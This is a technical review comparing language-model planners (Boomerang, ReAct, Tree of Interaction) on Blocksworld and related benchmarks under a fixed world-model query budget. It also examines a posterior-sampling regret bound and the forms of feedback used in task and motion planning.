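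A wider beam makes the shortage worse. It takes a few levels to fill, because the first level produces only two new states and the second only four. A beam of three spends 2, 4, 6 and 6 queries on its first four levels, and a beam of five spends 2, 4 and 8 on its first three. Neither then has enough of the 20 queries left to complete another level. On ten Blocksworld problems, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues solved three with a beam of two, two with a beam of three and two with a beam of five. Ten problems are too few to show a difference, but their explanation is also that a wider search can't go deep enough to reach the goal.

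*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) reports a similar effect when the budget limits language-model calls instead of world-model queries. Beam search with three states did well on two-step Blocksworld problems but fell behind on harder ones, because expanding three states at every depth used up the budget. The paper's alternative, Levin Tree Search, ranks partial sequences by d/π, where d is a sequence's length and π is its probability. LAZY ranks plan skeletons the same way, but Levin Tree Search takes π from the language model. If the search can generate every action, it expands at most d/π states before it reaches the end of a given sequence.

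The same expression helps to compare tree search with writing whole plans. Suppose only one 12-step plan works and the language model gives each correct step a probability of 0.9, so the whole plan has a probability of 0.9¹², or about 28%. Levin Tree Search would expand at most 42 states. Each expansion takes k queries, so with k = 2 the limit is 84 queries. A planner that sampled whole plans independently and ignored all feedback would need 3.5 attempts on average. At up to 12 queries per attempt, that is an average of at most 42 queries. The tree search figure is a worst case and the sampling figure is an average, but the extra factor of k comes from the branching.

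The 28% figure shows how much the whole-plan approach depends on the language model. Independent attempts would exceed the 20-query budget on many 12-step problems, so the planner also needs to reuse stored responses and learn from its errors.

### How the planners get stuck

In the 12-step Blocksworld problem where ReAct got stuck, the red block belonged at the bottom of the stack. ReAct picked it up to put it under other blocks, which the robot can't do, and then put it down again. This restored the earlier state, so picking up the red block again looked sensible from the latest part of the prompt. Because of its recency bias, the model didn't use the older feedback that could have broken the cycle. ReAct-Select failed in the same way.

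Tree of Interaction has the opposite problem, because its prompts contain no history. The language model rates each state using only that state and the problem description, so nothing the search has found elsewhere can affect the rating. In the mug run, the state "door open, holding mug" turns out to be a dead end at level 3. At level 4, the search reaches that state again by picking up the mug from the end of the counter, and the model will probably give it the same rating because the prompt is the same. The model also never compares two states directly, because it rates each one separately, and many states tie because there are only three labels.

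A few bad ratings can ruin a long search. If each cut of the beam has a 10% chance of wrongly dropping the right state, that state has a 66% chance of surviving the four cuts before the last level of a five-step problem, and a 31% chance of surviving the eleven cuts in a 12-step problem. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, by Chen, White and colleagues, studied database queries and mathematical reasoning. It found that tree search and *iterative correction*, in which the model repeatedly revises a complete answer, both need a judge of candidate solutions that is at least 90% accurate. Boomerang resembles iterative correction, but its judge is the world model, which by definition is always right about whether a plan works.

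#### Why Boomerang repeats failed plans

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that after many failures on long problems, Boomerang often proposed action sequences that had already failed, which suggests that the model fails to use feedback from early in the prompt. Large numbers of objects or actions make this worse by lengthening the prompt. An exact repeat uses no queries because every response is stored, but it uses a language-model call and one of the limited planning rounds, so a query count understates the problem.

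Recording a failure in the prompt may make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small language models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on tool calls and program repair. Choosing from a fixed set of four candidates, the models picked the failed call with a probability of 0.06 before it appeared in the prompt and 0.54 after the prompt included the call and its error message. Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral response and found that the text of the call accounted for 83% of the increase. Describing the failure without repeating the call removed 76% of the increase.

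Deleting the record is a poor solution. In Gumaan's tests, it multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6, because the model then received the same prompt that had produced the mistake. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. When they removed the latest completed call from the prompt, the model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the call was left in.

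The failed calls came from different sources, which can explain why a record of them raised the chance of repetition in Gumaan's experiment and lowered it in the Qwen3-8B experiment. Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, so the models were unlikely to choose them in the first place. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the agent had just chosen the calls itself. A planner's own failed plans are more like the second case, so Boomerang should keep its history. It might repeat itself less if the prompt described each failure in new words, but nobody has tested this on whole plans.

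Keeping the full history doesn't eliminate repetition either. In CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that need many tool calls, Qwen3-8B repeated a call and got the same result in 29.0% of runs with the full history, and in 57.3% when the agent summarised older steps to save space. The problem also affects stronger models. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it repeated itself and 12% of the others, though hard tasks may cause both the repetition and the failure. Training with DeLoop, which treats each repeated call as a bad example and the agent's next new action as a good one, reduced Qwen3-8B's repetition rate with summaries from 57.3% to 6.1%.

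### Faster adaptation or fewer branches

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that generative planners need fewer queries mainly because they adapt faster. In the mug task, Boomerang revises its plan from the second action onward after one error message. In a search algorithm, the language model can choose only among the states the algorithm offers, so it cannot change direction if they all lie in the same dead end. Boomerang also reached a dead end in the 12-step Blocksworld problem, but it started again from the initial state and found a working plan.

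Starting again explains only part of Boomerang's advantage over ReAct. A further test on 100 Blocksworld problems used Reflexion, which chooses one action at a time like ReAct but can return to the start and write down what went wrong. Reflexion was set to restart whenever it began to cycle. It did better than ReAct but worse than Boomerang, and it tended to cycle again after restarting. The Boomerang paper suggests that choosing single actions spreads the feedback over a longer prompt, making it harder to use. The test doesn't separate the effect of prompt length from that of planning the whole sequence at once.

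The comparison with Tree of Interaction is harder to interpret. For a five-step plan, the breadth-first version needs at least 16 queries and Boomerang needs five, even when both make all the right choices and neither has any feedback to adapt to. Also, only Boomerang lets the language model read the history. ReAct is a better comparison for the claim about adaptation because, like Boomerang, it makes one query per step and keeps its history.

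A search tree can include the history. In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the language model reads a short summary of every saved state, picks one to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. It then takes several actions from that state, with only the path leading to that state in the prompt. Li, Cheng and colleagues object to scoring each state in isolation because a state's value changes as other branches reveal new evidence.

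This gives the model the same freedom as ReAct-Select. Before special training, a nine-billion-parameter model returned to an earlier state in 43.0% of its runs on a software engineering benchmark. Reinforcement learning reduced that share to 12.2% while the success rate rose from 51.1% to 54.9%, so returning more often does not indicate better planning.

On a benchmark of research questions, a smaller trained model answered 48.8% correctly with TreeFlex and 41.5% with ReAct. But TreeFlex made 30.4 searches and document reads per question, compared with 5.4 for ReAct. Li and colleagues therefore also combined five ReAct runs by majority vote, which took 27.0 searches and reads and answered 44.0% correctly. TreeFlex's advantage over this combination was 4.8 percentage points, with a similar number of queries. A language model can evidently adapt within a search tree if it has access to the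 results from other branches.

Tree of Interaction could also branch less. It queries all k proposed actions before the language model rates the results. A lazy version could have the model predict where each action leads and rate the predictions, then query only the most promising action, much as Lazy Weighted A\* postpones its edge checks. With correct predictions and ratings, it would solve the mug task in five queries, the same as Boomerang with a correct first plan. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not test such a version. Comparing Boomerang with a lazy version that also had access to the history would show much more clearly whether writing whole plans helps a language model adapt.

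## Results under a fixed query budget

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared these planners in December 2024 using GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Their main test used 600 Blocksworld problems from PlanBench, a standard benchmark for planning by language models, and allowed 20 world-model queries per problem. A planner failed if it had no confirmed plan by then. They also ran Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner that reads problems in PDDL, with three heuristics and three search methods, and reported the best combination.

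### Blocksworld

The calls and tokens in the table are averages per problem.

| Planner | Solved | Mean queries | Solved with a shortest plan | Language-model calls | Input tokens | Cost of all 600 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boomerang | 78% | 12.15 | 69% | 5.7 | 38,236 | $229 |
| Classical planner | 63% | 14.67 | 63% | none | none | not reported |
| ReAct | 52% | 13.06 | 47% | 13.7 | 51,263 | $308 |
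| Tree of Interaction, depth-first | 37% | 16.91 | 33% | 28.3 | 23,454 | $141 |
| Tree of Interaction, breadth-first | 29% | 17.95 | 27% | 39.6 | 32,163 | $193 |

Boomerang came first, and the classical planner, which uses no language model, came second, ahead of the other three methods. With 600 problems, the standard error of each success rate is about two percentage points, so this order is unlikely to be due to chance.

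The mean number of queries is harder to interpret because each failure counts as 20 queries. Excluding failures, Boomerang used about 10 queries per solved problem and ReAct about 7. ReAct seems more efficient on this measure because it mostly solved problems with short plans and tended to cycle on longer ones. The classical planner and depth-first Tree of Interaction used about 12 queries per solved problem, and the breadth-first version about 13.

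The shortest-plan column mostly reflects how many problems each planner solved. The cap of 20 queries leaves little room for longer plans, and 88% to 93% of the plans found by each language-model method were shortest plans.

Boomerang was also the cheapest of the four interactive methods per solved problem, at $0.49. Depth-first Tree of Interaction cost $0.63, ReAct $0.99 and breadth-first Tree of Interaction $1.11.

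### One plan with no feedback

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write a single plan from a description and a worked example, with no chance to revise it. Running all 600 problems cost $3.63 when the model wrote the plan directly and $7.29 when it reasoned step by step first. With improved prompts, the two methods solved 12.3 and 14.8 percentage points more problems than ReAct, or about 64% and 67% respectively. The reported gains from the new prompts imply that plans from the original prompts solved about 34% and 48%.

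Part of the improvement came from easier rules. In Blocksworld, "pick-up" applies to a block on the table and "unstack" to a block on another block, but GPT-4 Turbo often used "pick-up" for both. The new prompt extended "pick-up" and "put-down" to cover both cases, which cut failures from invalid actions by 53%. Some plans that would have broken the original rules became valid without any better planning. The step-by-step prompt also told GPT-4 Turbo to repeat the goal after every action, because the model sometimes switched goals partway through.

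These results show roughly how much feedback improved GPT-4 Turbo's planning. Boomerang's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of a single reasoned plan with the original prompt, and 11 points higher than that of a single reasoned plan with the improved prompt. The prompts also differed in other ways, but the worked example probably mattered little, since adding one to Boomerang's prompt made no difference on ten Blocksworld problems.

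A single plan must still pass a check in the world model before a robot can use it, but the check takes at most one query per step. ReAct also makes one query per step and can adjust to each result, so it should have done better than a plan written without feedback. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues again attribute the shortfall to ReAct's long history.

### Logistics, Grippers and cooking

Three of the planners ran on 100 problems in each of three further domains. In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. In Grippers, robots carry balls between rooms. In Robotouille, a simulated robot cook should do other things while it waits for steps that take time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within the query budget.

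| Domain | Boomerang | Tree of Interaction, depth-first | Classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 82 | 4 | 5 |
| Grippers | 89 | 31 | 13 |
| Robotouille | 57 | 17 | not applicable |

The classical planner could not run on Robotouille, which has no PDDL description. It did far worse in Logistics and Grippers than in Blocksworld because each state has many more possible actions, and the planner expands them without any information about which ones make sense. When it ran past the budget, its best configurations needed an average of 82 queries in Logistics and 112 in Grippers, compared with 15.5 and 11.4 for Boomerang. The number of queries depended heavily on the choice of heuristic, and one configuration averaged 1,682 in Grippers.

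Logistics plans also tend to be long, and depth-first Tree of Interaction can go no deeper than ten steps within the budget. This explains part of Boomerang's lead in Logistics.

### What the counts measure

None of these world models was slow to query. On Blocksworld, Boomerang made 2.5 fewer queries per problem than the classical planner but 5.7 more language-model calls. Whether it would save time with a slower world model depends on how long a query takes compared with a language-model call.

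Slow queries also tend to fail for different reasons. An invalid action in Blocksworld breaks a rule the model could have known in advance, such as the robot being able to hold only one block. A robot's motion planner may reject an action because the forearm doesn't fit through a gap, which a text description is unlikely to mention. The experiment therefore tests how well a language model uses feedback about rules, but provides little evidence of how well it uses feedback about geometry.

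The classical planner's 14.67 queries in the table are steps of its internal search, so this count has a different meaning from the others. The planner's heuristic, landmark-cut, uses the full PDDL definitions of what each action requires and changes. It simplifies the problem by assuming that actions never undo anything, finds sets of actions from which any plan must include at least one, and adds up their costs to estimate the distance to the goal. A program with these definitions can work out the result of any action without a separate world model. It could search internally, then submit its finished plan for confirmation at one query per step, which is the fewest possible.

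GPT-4 Turbo had much less information. The Blocksworld description it received named the four actions but left out most of their preconditions, so the model had to recall the rules from training or learn them from error messages. Boomerang's result is impressive given these omissions, but it doesn't mean that a classical planner with a correct symbolic model needs more outside help than a language model.

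A robot's symbolic model leaves out most of the geometry, so a classical planner would need real queries to get it. For robot planning, PDDLStream's optimistic algorithms would be a better comparison for Boomerang, since they also assume the missing facts and test only those that a chosen plan skeleton needs.

### Two figures for Boomerang

The main text of the 2024 paper reports that Boomerang solved 78% of Blocksworld problems with 12.15 queries on average, but an appendix reports 85% and 10.67 queries. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do not explain the difference. The appendix's standard error of 1.5 percentage points is right for 600 problems, so the higher figure does not come from a small sample. The success rates for Logistics and Grippers are the same in the appendix and the main text.

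The query cap explains a similar gap in the classical planner's figures, which are 17.75 queries in the appendix and 14.67 in the main text. The appendix counts every query in searches that ran past 20, while the main text counts each of those searches as 20 queries. Removing the cap could also raise Boomerang's success rate, because some slow problems would count as solved, but it can't lower the average number of queries over the same 600 runs.

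The appendix figure might instead be an average over solved problems only, without the cap. Based on the main-text figures, that average would be at least 10.8 queries, slightly too high to match 10.67. There may also have been a second set of runs, since GPT-4 Turbo's plans varied randomly. But random variation alone would rarely produce a difference of seven percentage points, about three standard errors, so the prompt or the code would probably have changed too. Both of Boomerang's success rates are well above the classical planner's 63%.

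### Whole plans and single actions in a later test

Nobody appears to have rerun Boomerang and Tree of Interaction with a newer model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) reports the closest later test. It used 50 tasks described in prose, with a hidden PDDL model to check every action. The tasks came from five domains, two of them new, and 40 had a solution. In the *offline* tests, the language model wrote a complete plan without feedback. In the *online* tests, it took one action at a time and could inspect the state at any point, but an invalid action ended the attempt.

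The table gives the percentage of solvable tasks that the two stronger models solved. The last column is an average over all four models tested.

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, written directly | 57.5 | 45.0 | 1,500 |
| One plan after step-by-step reasoning | 77.5 | 62.5 | 4,300 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 42.5 | 35.0 | 32,300 |
| ReAct | 40.0 | 32.5 | 25,600 |
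| Reflexion | 35.0 | 27.5 | 28,700 |

All four models did worse online than offline. The online setting is no harder if the agent has enough steps, because it can write a full plan first and then carry it out. Online, the models inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and invalid actions ended about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan. The result agrees with the 2024 finding that single plans beat ReAct, but this comparison used the same rules for both.

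The test does not show how well a model revises a plan. Boomerang learns from invalid actions, but here a single invalid action ended the attempt. Reflexion had only one attempt, during which it could reflect only on badly formed requests. Tree of Thoughts built its plans without a world model, so it only loosely resembles Tree of Interaction. With 40 tasks, no difference among the offline methods or among the online methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

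Tree search also did poorly in *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), which used ALFWorld's household tasks and gave every method the same language model and access to a world model. The tree-search planner RAP solved 28.6% of the tasks with a normalised budget of 0.42. The paper's own method, which varies how far it looks ahead, solved 41.4% with a budget of 0.25.

### Reasoning models

None of the models so far was a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. They found that it planned much more accurately than earlier language models, but it was slow, and its cost was high and hard to predict. Other ways of using extra computation did just as well for the same money. Building o1 into a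 larger system that used more computation on each problem improved its results further.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They say PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps, although the sample prompts in the 2024 paper show a problem with eight blocks. Their own problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. Each model wrote one plan per task without tools or feedback, and a separate program checked it. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

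Every task also has an obfuscated version, in which random strings replace all meaningful names. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but a language model can no longer use what it learned in training about trucks or blocks. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| Planner | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
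| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4 Turbo, solved only 6% of these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best classical planner, including 34 of the 45 in Blocksworld, where the classical planner solved 29. It solved fewer in Sokoban (15 against 22), which involves pushing boxes through narrow passages, and in Rovers (16 against 31).

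Memory of well-known puzzles explains only part of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure, even with random names. In the four domains it never recognised, its total fell only from 141 tasks to 134.

PlanBench also has obfuscated problems, including a Blocksworld variant called Mystery Blocksworld. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of 50 of these problems. Gemini-3-flash solved 97.0% by writing plans directly, and GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. Across four PlanBench datasets, GPT-5.4 averaged 28% and the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, so the scores may depend heavily on how much reasoning each model did. A language model graded the plans against reference solutions. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 plans for Mystery Blocksworld three times, the success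 rate varied by six percentage points, far less than the gap between the models.

La Malfa and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into PDDL and pass it to a classical planner, which raised its score on Mystery Blocksworld to 100%. A language model used this way supplies the symbolic model and does not rank states or write plans. The classical planner's advantage in the 2024 experiment came from having such a symbolic model.

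Reasoning models can still struggle when they interact with an environment. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent based on OpenAI's o3 solved 60% to 80% of the solvable Blocksworld scenarios, depending on the category. But it identified every impossible scenario, while the older models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did so in only 8.9% of attempts. This ability matters a lot under a query budget, because a planner that can't recognise an impossible goal will use up all its queries.

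### If the first plan is usually right

If a model nearly always planned correctly at the first attempt, Boomerang would still need fewer queries than Tree of Interaction, but only because of Tree of Interaction's extra branching, which a lazy version could remove. Boomerang's faster adaptation, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues consider its main strength, would matter little because there would be few errors to adapt to.

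Reasoning models also make the two uses harder to tell apart. A model that tries several alternatives in its own text before it answers is doing some of the search that Tree of Interaction does with queries. This search takes a lot of computation. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), QwQ-32B typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each Mystery Blocksworld problem it solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens on Corrêa and colleagues' obfuscated tasks.

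The choice of method could matter as much as before on tasks where the first plan still fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks with normal names, even though its prompt contained the complete rules. Nobody has tested whether it would need fewer queries to recover by rewriting the whole plan or by searching a tree. A fixed cap of 20 queries would be too low for such a test because many of the plans are far longer than 20 steps. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues instead allow three times as many steps as the shortest plan, with a minimum of 20.

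First plans will also fail when the prompt leaves out something that only the world model can reveal. If the description of the kitchen doesn't mention that the mug is too tall to pass over the box, the planner can't rule out the gap behind the box by reasoning alone. It needs at least one query to find out, and how many more it uses depends on what it learns from the failure.

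## What the regret bound for whole-plan proposals guarantees

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why Boomerang makes few queries. They treat each plan the language model writes as a random draw from its beliefs about how the world works, and from this they derive a limit on the number of infeasible actions Boomerang queries. The limit comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

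### Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyse a method known as PSRL, which applies the idea behind PSMP to a whole world instead of a roadmap. The learner doesn't know the real world M, meaning the probabilities of what each action leads to and the reward for each step. It starts with a prior over possible worlds and acts in episodes of τ steps. In each episode k, it does the following:

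1. Draw one world Mₖ at random from the current posterior.
2. Work out the policy πₖ that would earn the most reward if Mₖ were the real world.
3. Follow πₖ for the whole episode.
4. Update the posterior with the results.

Suppose a planner gives a 70% probability to worlds where the mug can reach the gap behind the box. If it draws one of these worlds, it tries to place the mug there directly. If that fails, all such worlds drop to zero probability, so after the next draw it moves the box first. Before the planner starts, the expected number of failed placements under its probabilities is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because a placement fails only if the planner draws a world where the gap is reachable (0.7) and the real gap is unreachable (0.3).

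*Regret* is the reward a learner misses by not following the best policy from the start. *Bayesian regret* is the average of this over worlds drawn from the prior:

**BayesRegret(T) = E[ Σₖ ( V(π, M) − V(πₖ, M) ) ].**

Here V(π, M) is the expected reward of policy π in world M during one episode, π is the best policy for M, and the sum covers all episodes within T time steps.

The proof starts from the fact that, given the history so far, the real world and the drawn world have the same probability distribution. So on average, the best policy earns as much in the real world as πₖ would earn in Mₖ. The average regret therefore equals how much more the chosen policies would earn in their drawn worlds than in the real one, and following those policies provides the data that corrects these overestimates. With S states and A actions, Osband and colleagues prove that Bayesian regret is at most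 of order τS√(AT log(SAT)) for any prior. Because this bound grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step approaches zero.

### The argument for Boomerang

The argument has five parts:

1. The problem description φ gives the language model a prior over worlds, and the history Hₜ turns it into a posterior P(M | φ, Hₜ).
2. When the model reasons before writing a plan, it draws one world Mₜ from this posterior.
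3. The plan it writes is optimal for Mₜ.
4. A feasible transition has reward 0 and an infeasible one −1, so the regret of a plan is its number of infeasible transitions.
5. The bound for PSRL therefore applies. After T planning rounds, with τ as the length of the longest path, Bayesian regret is at most of order **τ√(SAT log(SAT))**.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues take the proof of the last step from the 2013 paper, but in that paper's bound S is outside the square root. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) moved S inside the square root for priors under which each state-action pair is independent of the others. The 2013 and 2016 papers also define T as the number of time steps, and one planning round can contain up to τ time steps.

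The units are easy to correct, but the independence assumption fits a language model poorly. Under an independent prior, an error in one state provides no information about any other state. A language model can learn from one error message that a block can't be lifted while another is on top of it, a rule that holds for every arrangement of the blocks. The bound doesn't account for this ability to generalize, which is the main reason for using a language model.

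### Whether the premises hold

The bound holds on average over worlds drawn from the language model's prior, so it applies only if that prior matches the distribution of worlds where the model is used. If the prior assigns zero probability to the real world, feedback cannot correct the error.

In a deterministic world, a single failure of a plan rules out every world in which that plan works. An exact posterior sampler would therefore never propose the plan again, but GPT-4 Turbo often did on long problems. The bound may not hold when updating is only approximate. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) studies posterior sampling for repeated single choices and shows that a small, constant error in the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to T. For some kinds of error, adding a limited number of purely random choices restores slower growth.

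In the eight-block problem described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo's written reasoning included the requirement that block a go on block g, but its plan never moved block a. This was a planning mistake, since the plan was not optimal even for the world described in that reasoning. The failed plan's regret was still zero because it contained no invalid action.

Regret here is the number of infeasible transitions queried. Boomerang made seven queries in the mug example, and the bound covers only the one that was infeasible. A good bound on infeasible queries would still be useful for a robot, because these are often the ones that run until the time limit. But each failed plan can also include up to τ − 1 new valid queries, which the bound does not count.

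### The bound in numbers

Five blocks can stand on a table in 501 arrangements when the gripper is empty. Suppose there are ten actions, 20 planning rounds and a longest path of 12 steps, and set the unspecified constant in the bound to 1. The limit is then

**12 × √(501 × 10 × 20 × ln(100,200)) ≈ 12,900 infeasible transitions.**

Boomerang stops each plan at its first error, so 20 plans can reveal at most 20 infeasible actions. The formula that gives 12,900 doesn't fall below one infeasible transition per plan until about 18 million plans, so before that point it is consistent with every plan failing. The published theorems give even larger numbers once T is converted to 240 time steps. The 2013 formula gives about 1.1 million with a constant of 1, and the 2016 formula gives about 516,000 with the constant of 10 from its proof.

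Counting gives a tighter bound. T plans reveal at most T infeasible actions. The planner also stores responses, so each state-action pair can be a new infeasible query only once, which limits the total to SA. The smaller of T and SA can't exceed the square root of their product, so the number of infeasible queries is at most √(SAT). This is below the Boomerang bound with a constant of 1, and it requires no prior or posterior. Even a planner that wrote random plans would satisfy this bound, so the theorem can't explain why Boomerang needs fewer queries than other planners.

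A defender could reply that the connection to posterior sampling explains the design even if the bound is loose. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues only conjecture that this connection accounts for Boomerang's success. Loose bounds can also predict how difficulty grows with problem size. Osband and Van Roy ran three algorithms on chains of up to 100 states, and learning times grew with chain length at almost exactly the rates suggested by two proven bounds and one conjectured bound. There is no comparable measurement for Boomerang. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that language models behave at least roughly like posterior samplers.

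### Planners that represent beliefs explicitly

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Reason for Future, Act for Now*, derive a bound that suits language models better. In their method, RAFA, the model uses its memory of past feedback to predict the results of possible actions and rate them. It searches these predictions for a good sequence, takes only the first action, then plans again from the new state. With an accurate enough planner, the main term of the regret bound for RAFA's exploring versions is of order

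**L√(I × T) / (1 − γ).**

L limits the size of the values involved, γ is the discount on future rewards, and I is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the world over T steps. The bound depends on I instead of S and A, so it is smaller for a model that already encodes most of the rules.

The proof assumes that the language model's predictions match exact Bayesian predictions for any history. The basic version of RAFA averages over possible worlds instead of sampling one, and its bound needs another assumption about how well predictions carry over to states on the best path. A posterior-sampling version avoids that assumption but requires a way to sample worlds from the model's posterior. Liu and colleagues suggest approximating that sampling by giving the model random resamples of its memory.

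The RAFA experiments used ordinary tree search. With GPT-4, RAFA solved 93% of Game of 24 problems, compared with 81% for Tree of Thoughts at the same search width. With an older model, it completed 99% of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 93% for Reflexion and 62% for ReAct. These results show that replanning with feedback works well, but the experiments didn't test whether the model's predictions are Bayesian.

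In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) instead build PSRL from three language-model roles. One model keeps a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty. A second uses the summary to write one plausible hypothesis about the world, and a third acts as if that hypothesis were true. They compared this agent with other language-model agents or with the standard algorithm, mostly using GPT-4o.

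| Task | What the agent had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five-option bandit, 100 choices | The option that pays 60% of the time, when the others pay 40% | Lower regret than standard posterior sampling, but only with extra randomness |
| Customer service, 20 turns | The solution to a customer's problem | Well ahead of other agents when the prior included the true solution |
| RiverSwim, three states | A large reward at the end of an upstream swim that often fails | GPT-4o failed; o1-mini matched standard PSRL |
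| Combination lock, eight attempts | One of 720 codes | Lower regret than other agents |
| Wordle, six attempts | A five-letter word | Lower regret than other agents |

The lock and Wordle tasks are closest to Boomerang's problem because the agent proposes a whole sequence and learns which parts were wrong. In Wordle, the best rival agent had no statistically significant lead over the PSRL agent with GPT-4o, even when the rival used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

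The other tasks show how the premises can fail. In customer service, the prior that GPT-4o wrote sometimes left out the true solution. In the bandit task, the draws depended on *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperatures up to 1, GPT-4o often favoured whichever option had given the most reward so far, and it needed 1.2 to explore properly. Boomerang used a different model and task, but it ran at 0.7, so its plans may have varied less than draws from a posterior should. In a longer version of RiverSwim, even o1-mini had trouble planning when outcomes were random, although that would matter less with a deterministic world model.

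### Whether language models sample from a posterior

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues support their argument with earlier work on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network trained to predict the best action from a history of actions and rewards. In theory, it becomes a posterior sampler with unlimited training data and a flexible enough network. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested this on trained networks using two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet:

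- **Only the relevant information matters.** Reordering the history, or changing it in any way that preserves its information about the world, leaves the probability of each action unchanged.
- **Beliefs don't drift predictably.** If the network imagines future results from its own predictions, its action probabilities after those results must on average equal its current ones.

The networks violated both conditions in three kinds of bandit problem, even when they earned almost as much reward as a true posterior sampler. Good performance is therefore weak evidence of posterior sampling. The recency bias in ReAct and ReAct-Select looks like a violation of the first condition, because the order of responses from a deterministic world model carries no information about the world.

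General-purpose language models can update their probabilities more accurately when they reason explicitly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models a prior and a series of experimental results, then compared their stated probabilities with the exact answer. One test used fictional proteins with randomly generated properties, so the models couldn't rely on memory. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly when a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten results. With code execution, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. Boomerang used GPT-4 Turbo, so a current model might come much closer to the updating that the theorem assumes. But the models in these tests received the prior and the rules relating results to hypotheses, whereas Boomerang's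 model has to supply both from its own knowledge.

Accurate updating also doesn't guarantee good exploration. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose experiments on seven datasets. The models gave new results too much weight and kept choosing options close to what had already worked, although they intended to explore. Removing the history from the prompt restored exploration. Boomerang needs the error messages in its history, but a written summary of beliefs, as in Arumugam and Griffiths's agent, might preserve what it learns from them without the long history.

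Training is another option. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning designed to teach exploration produced more varied attempts and higher success rates. But success alone would not make the model a posterior sampler. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that many different beliefs can lead to the same choice, so a model can match a Bayesian decision-maker's actions without computing a posterior.

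None of these experiments tested whole plans. A simple test for Boomerang would be to shuffle the failed plans in its prompt, keeping each plan with its error message, and sample many new plans from each ordering. If the model were sampling from a posterior, the order would not change how often it proposed each new plan.

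## Language models in planning problems with real geometry

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested Boomerang without real geometry, but since 2023 several groups have built task and motion planners around language models. In most of these systems, a query is one attempt to find a motion for a single action.

### Forms of feedback

A motion planner normally returns either a path or nothing. The surrounding system can give the language model more information, but some of that information takes extra computation. The table shows five kinds of feedback for the mug task with the box still on the shelf.

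| Feedback | Example | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Bare failure | The plan failed | None |
| Failed action | "Place mug on shelf" failed | None |
| Cause | The mug would collide with the box, or the arm can't reach the spot | A collision check and an inverse-kinematics calculation |
| Occlusion fact | The box is in the way of placing the mug on the shelf | A path search and collision tests for many possible actions, before the first plan |
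| Image | A picture of the scene where planning got stuck | A simulator that can render the scene |

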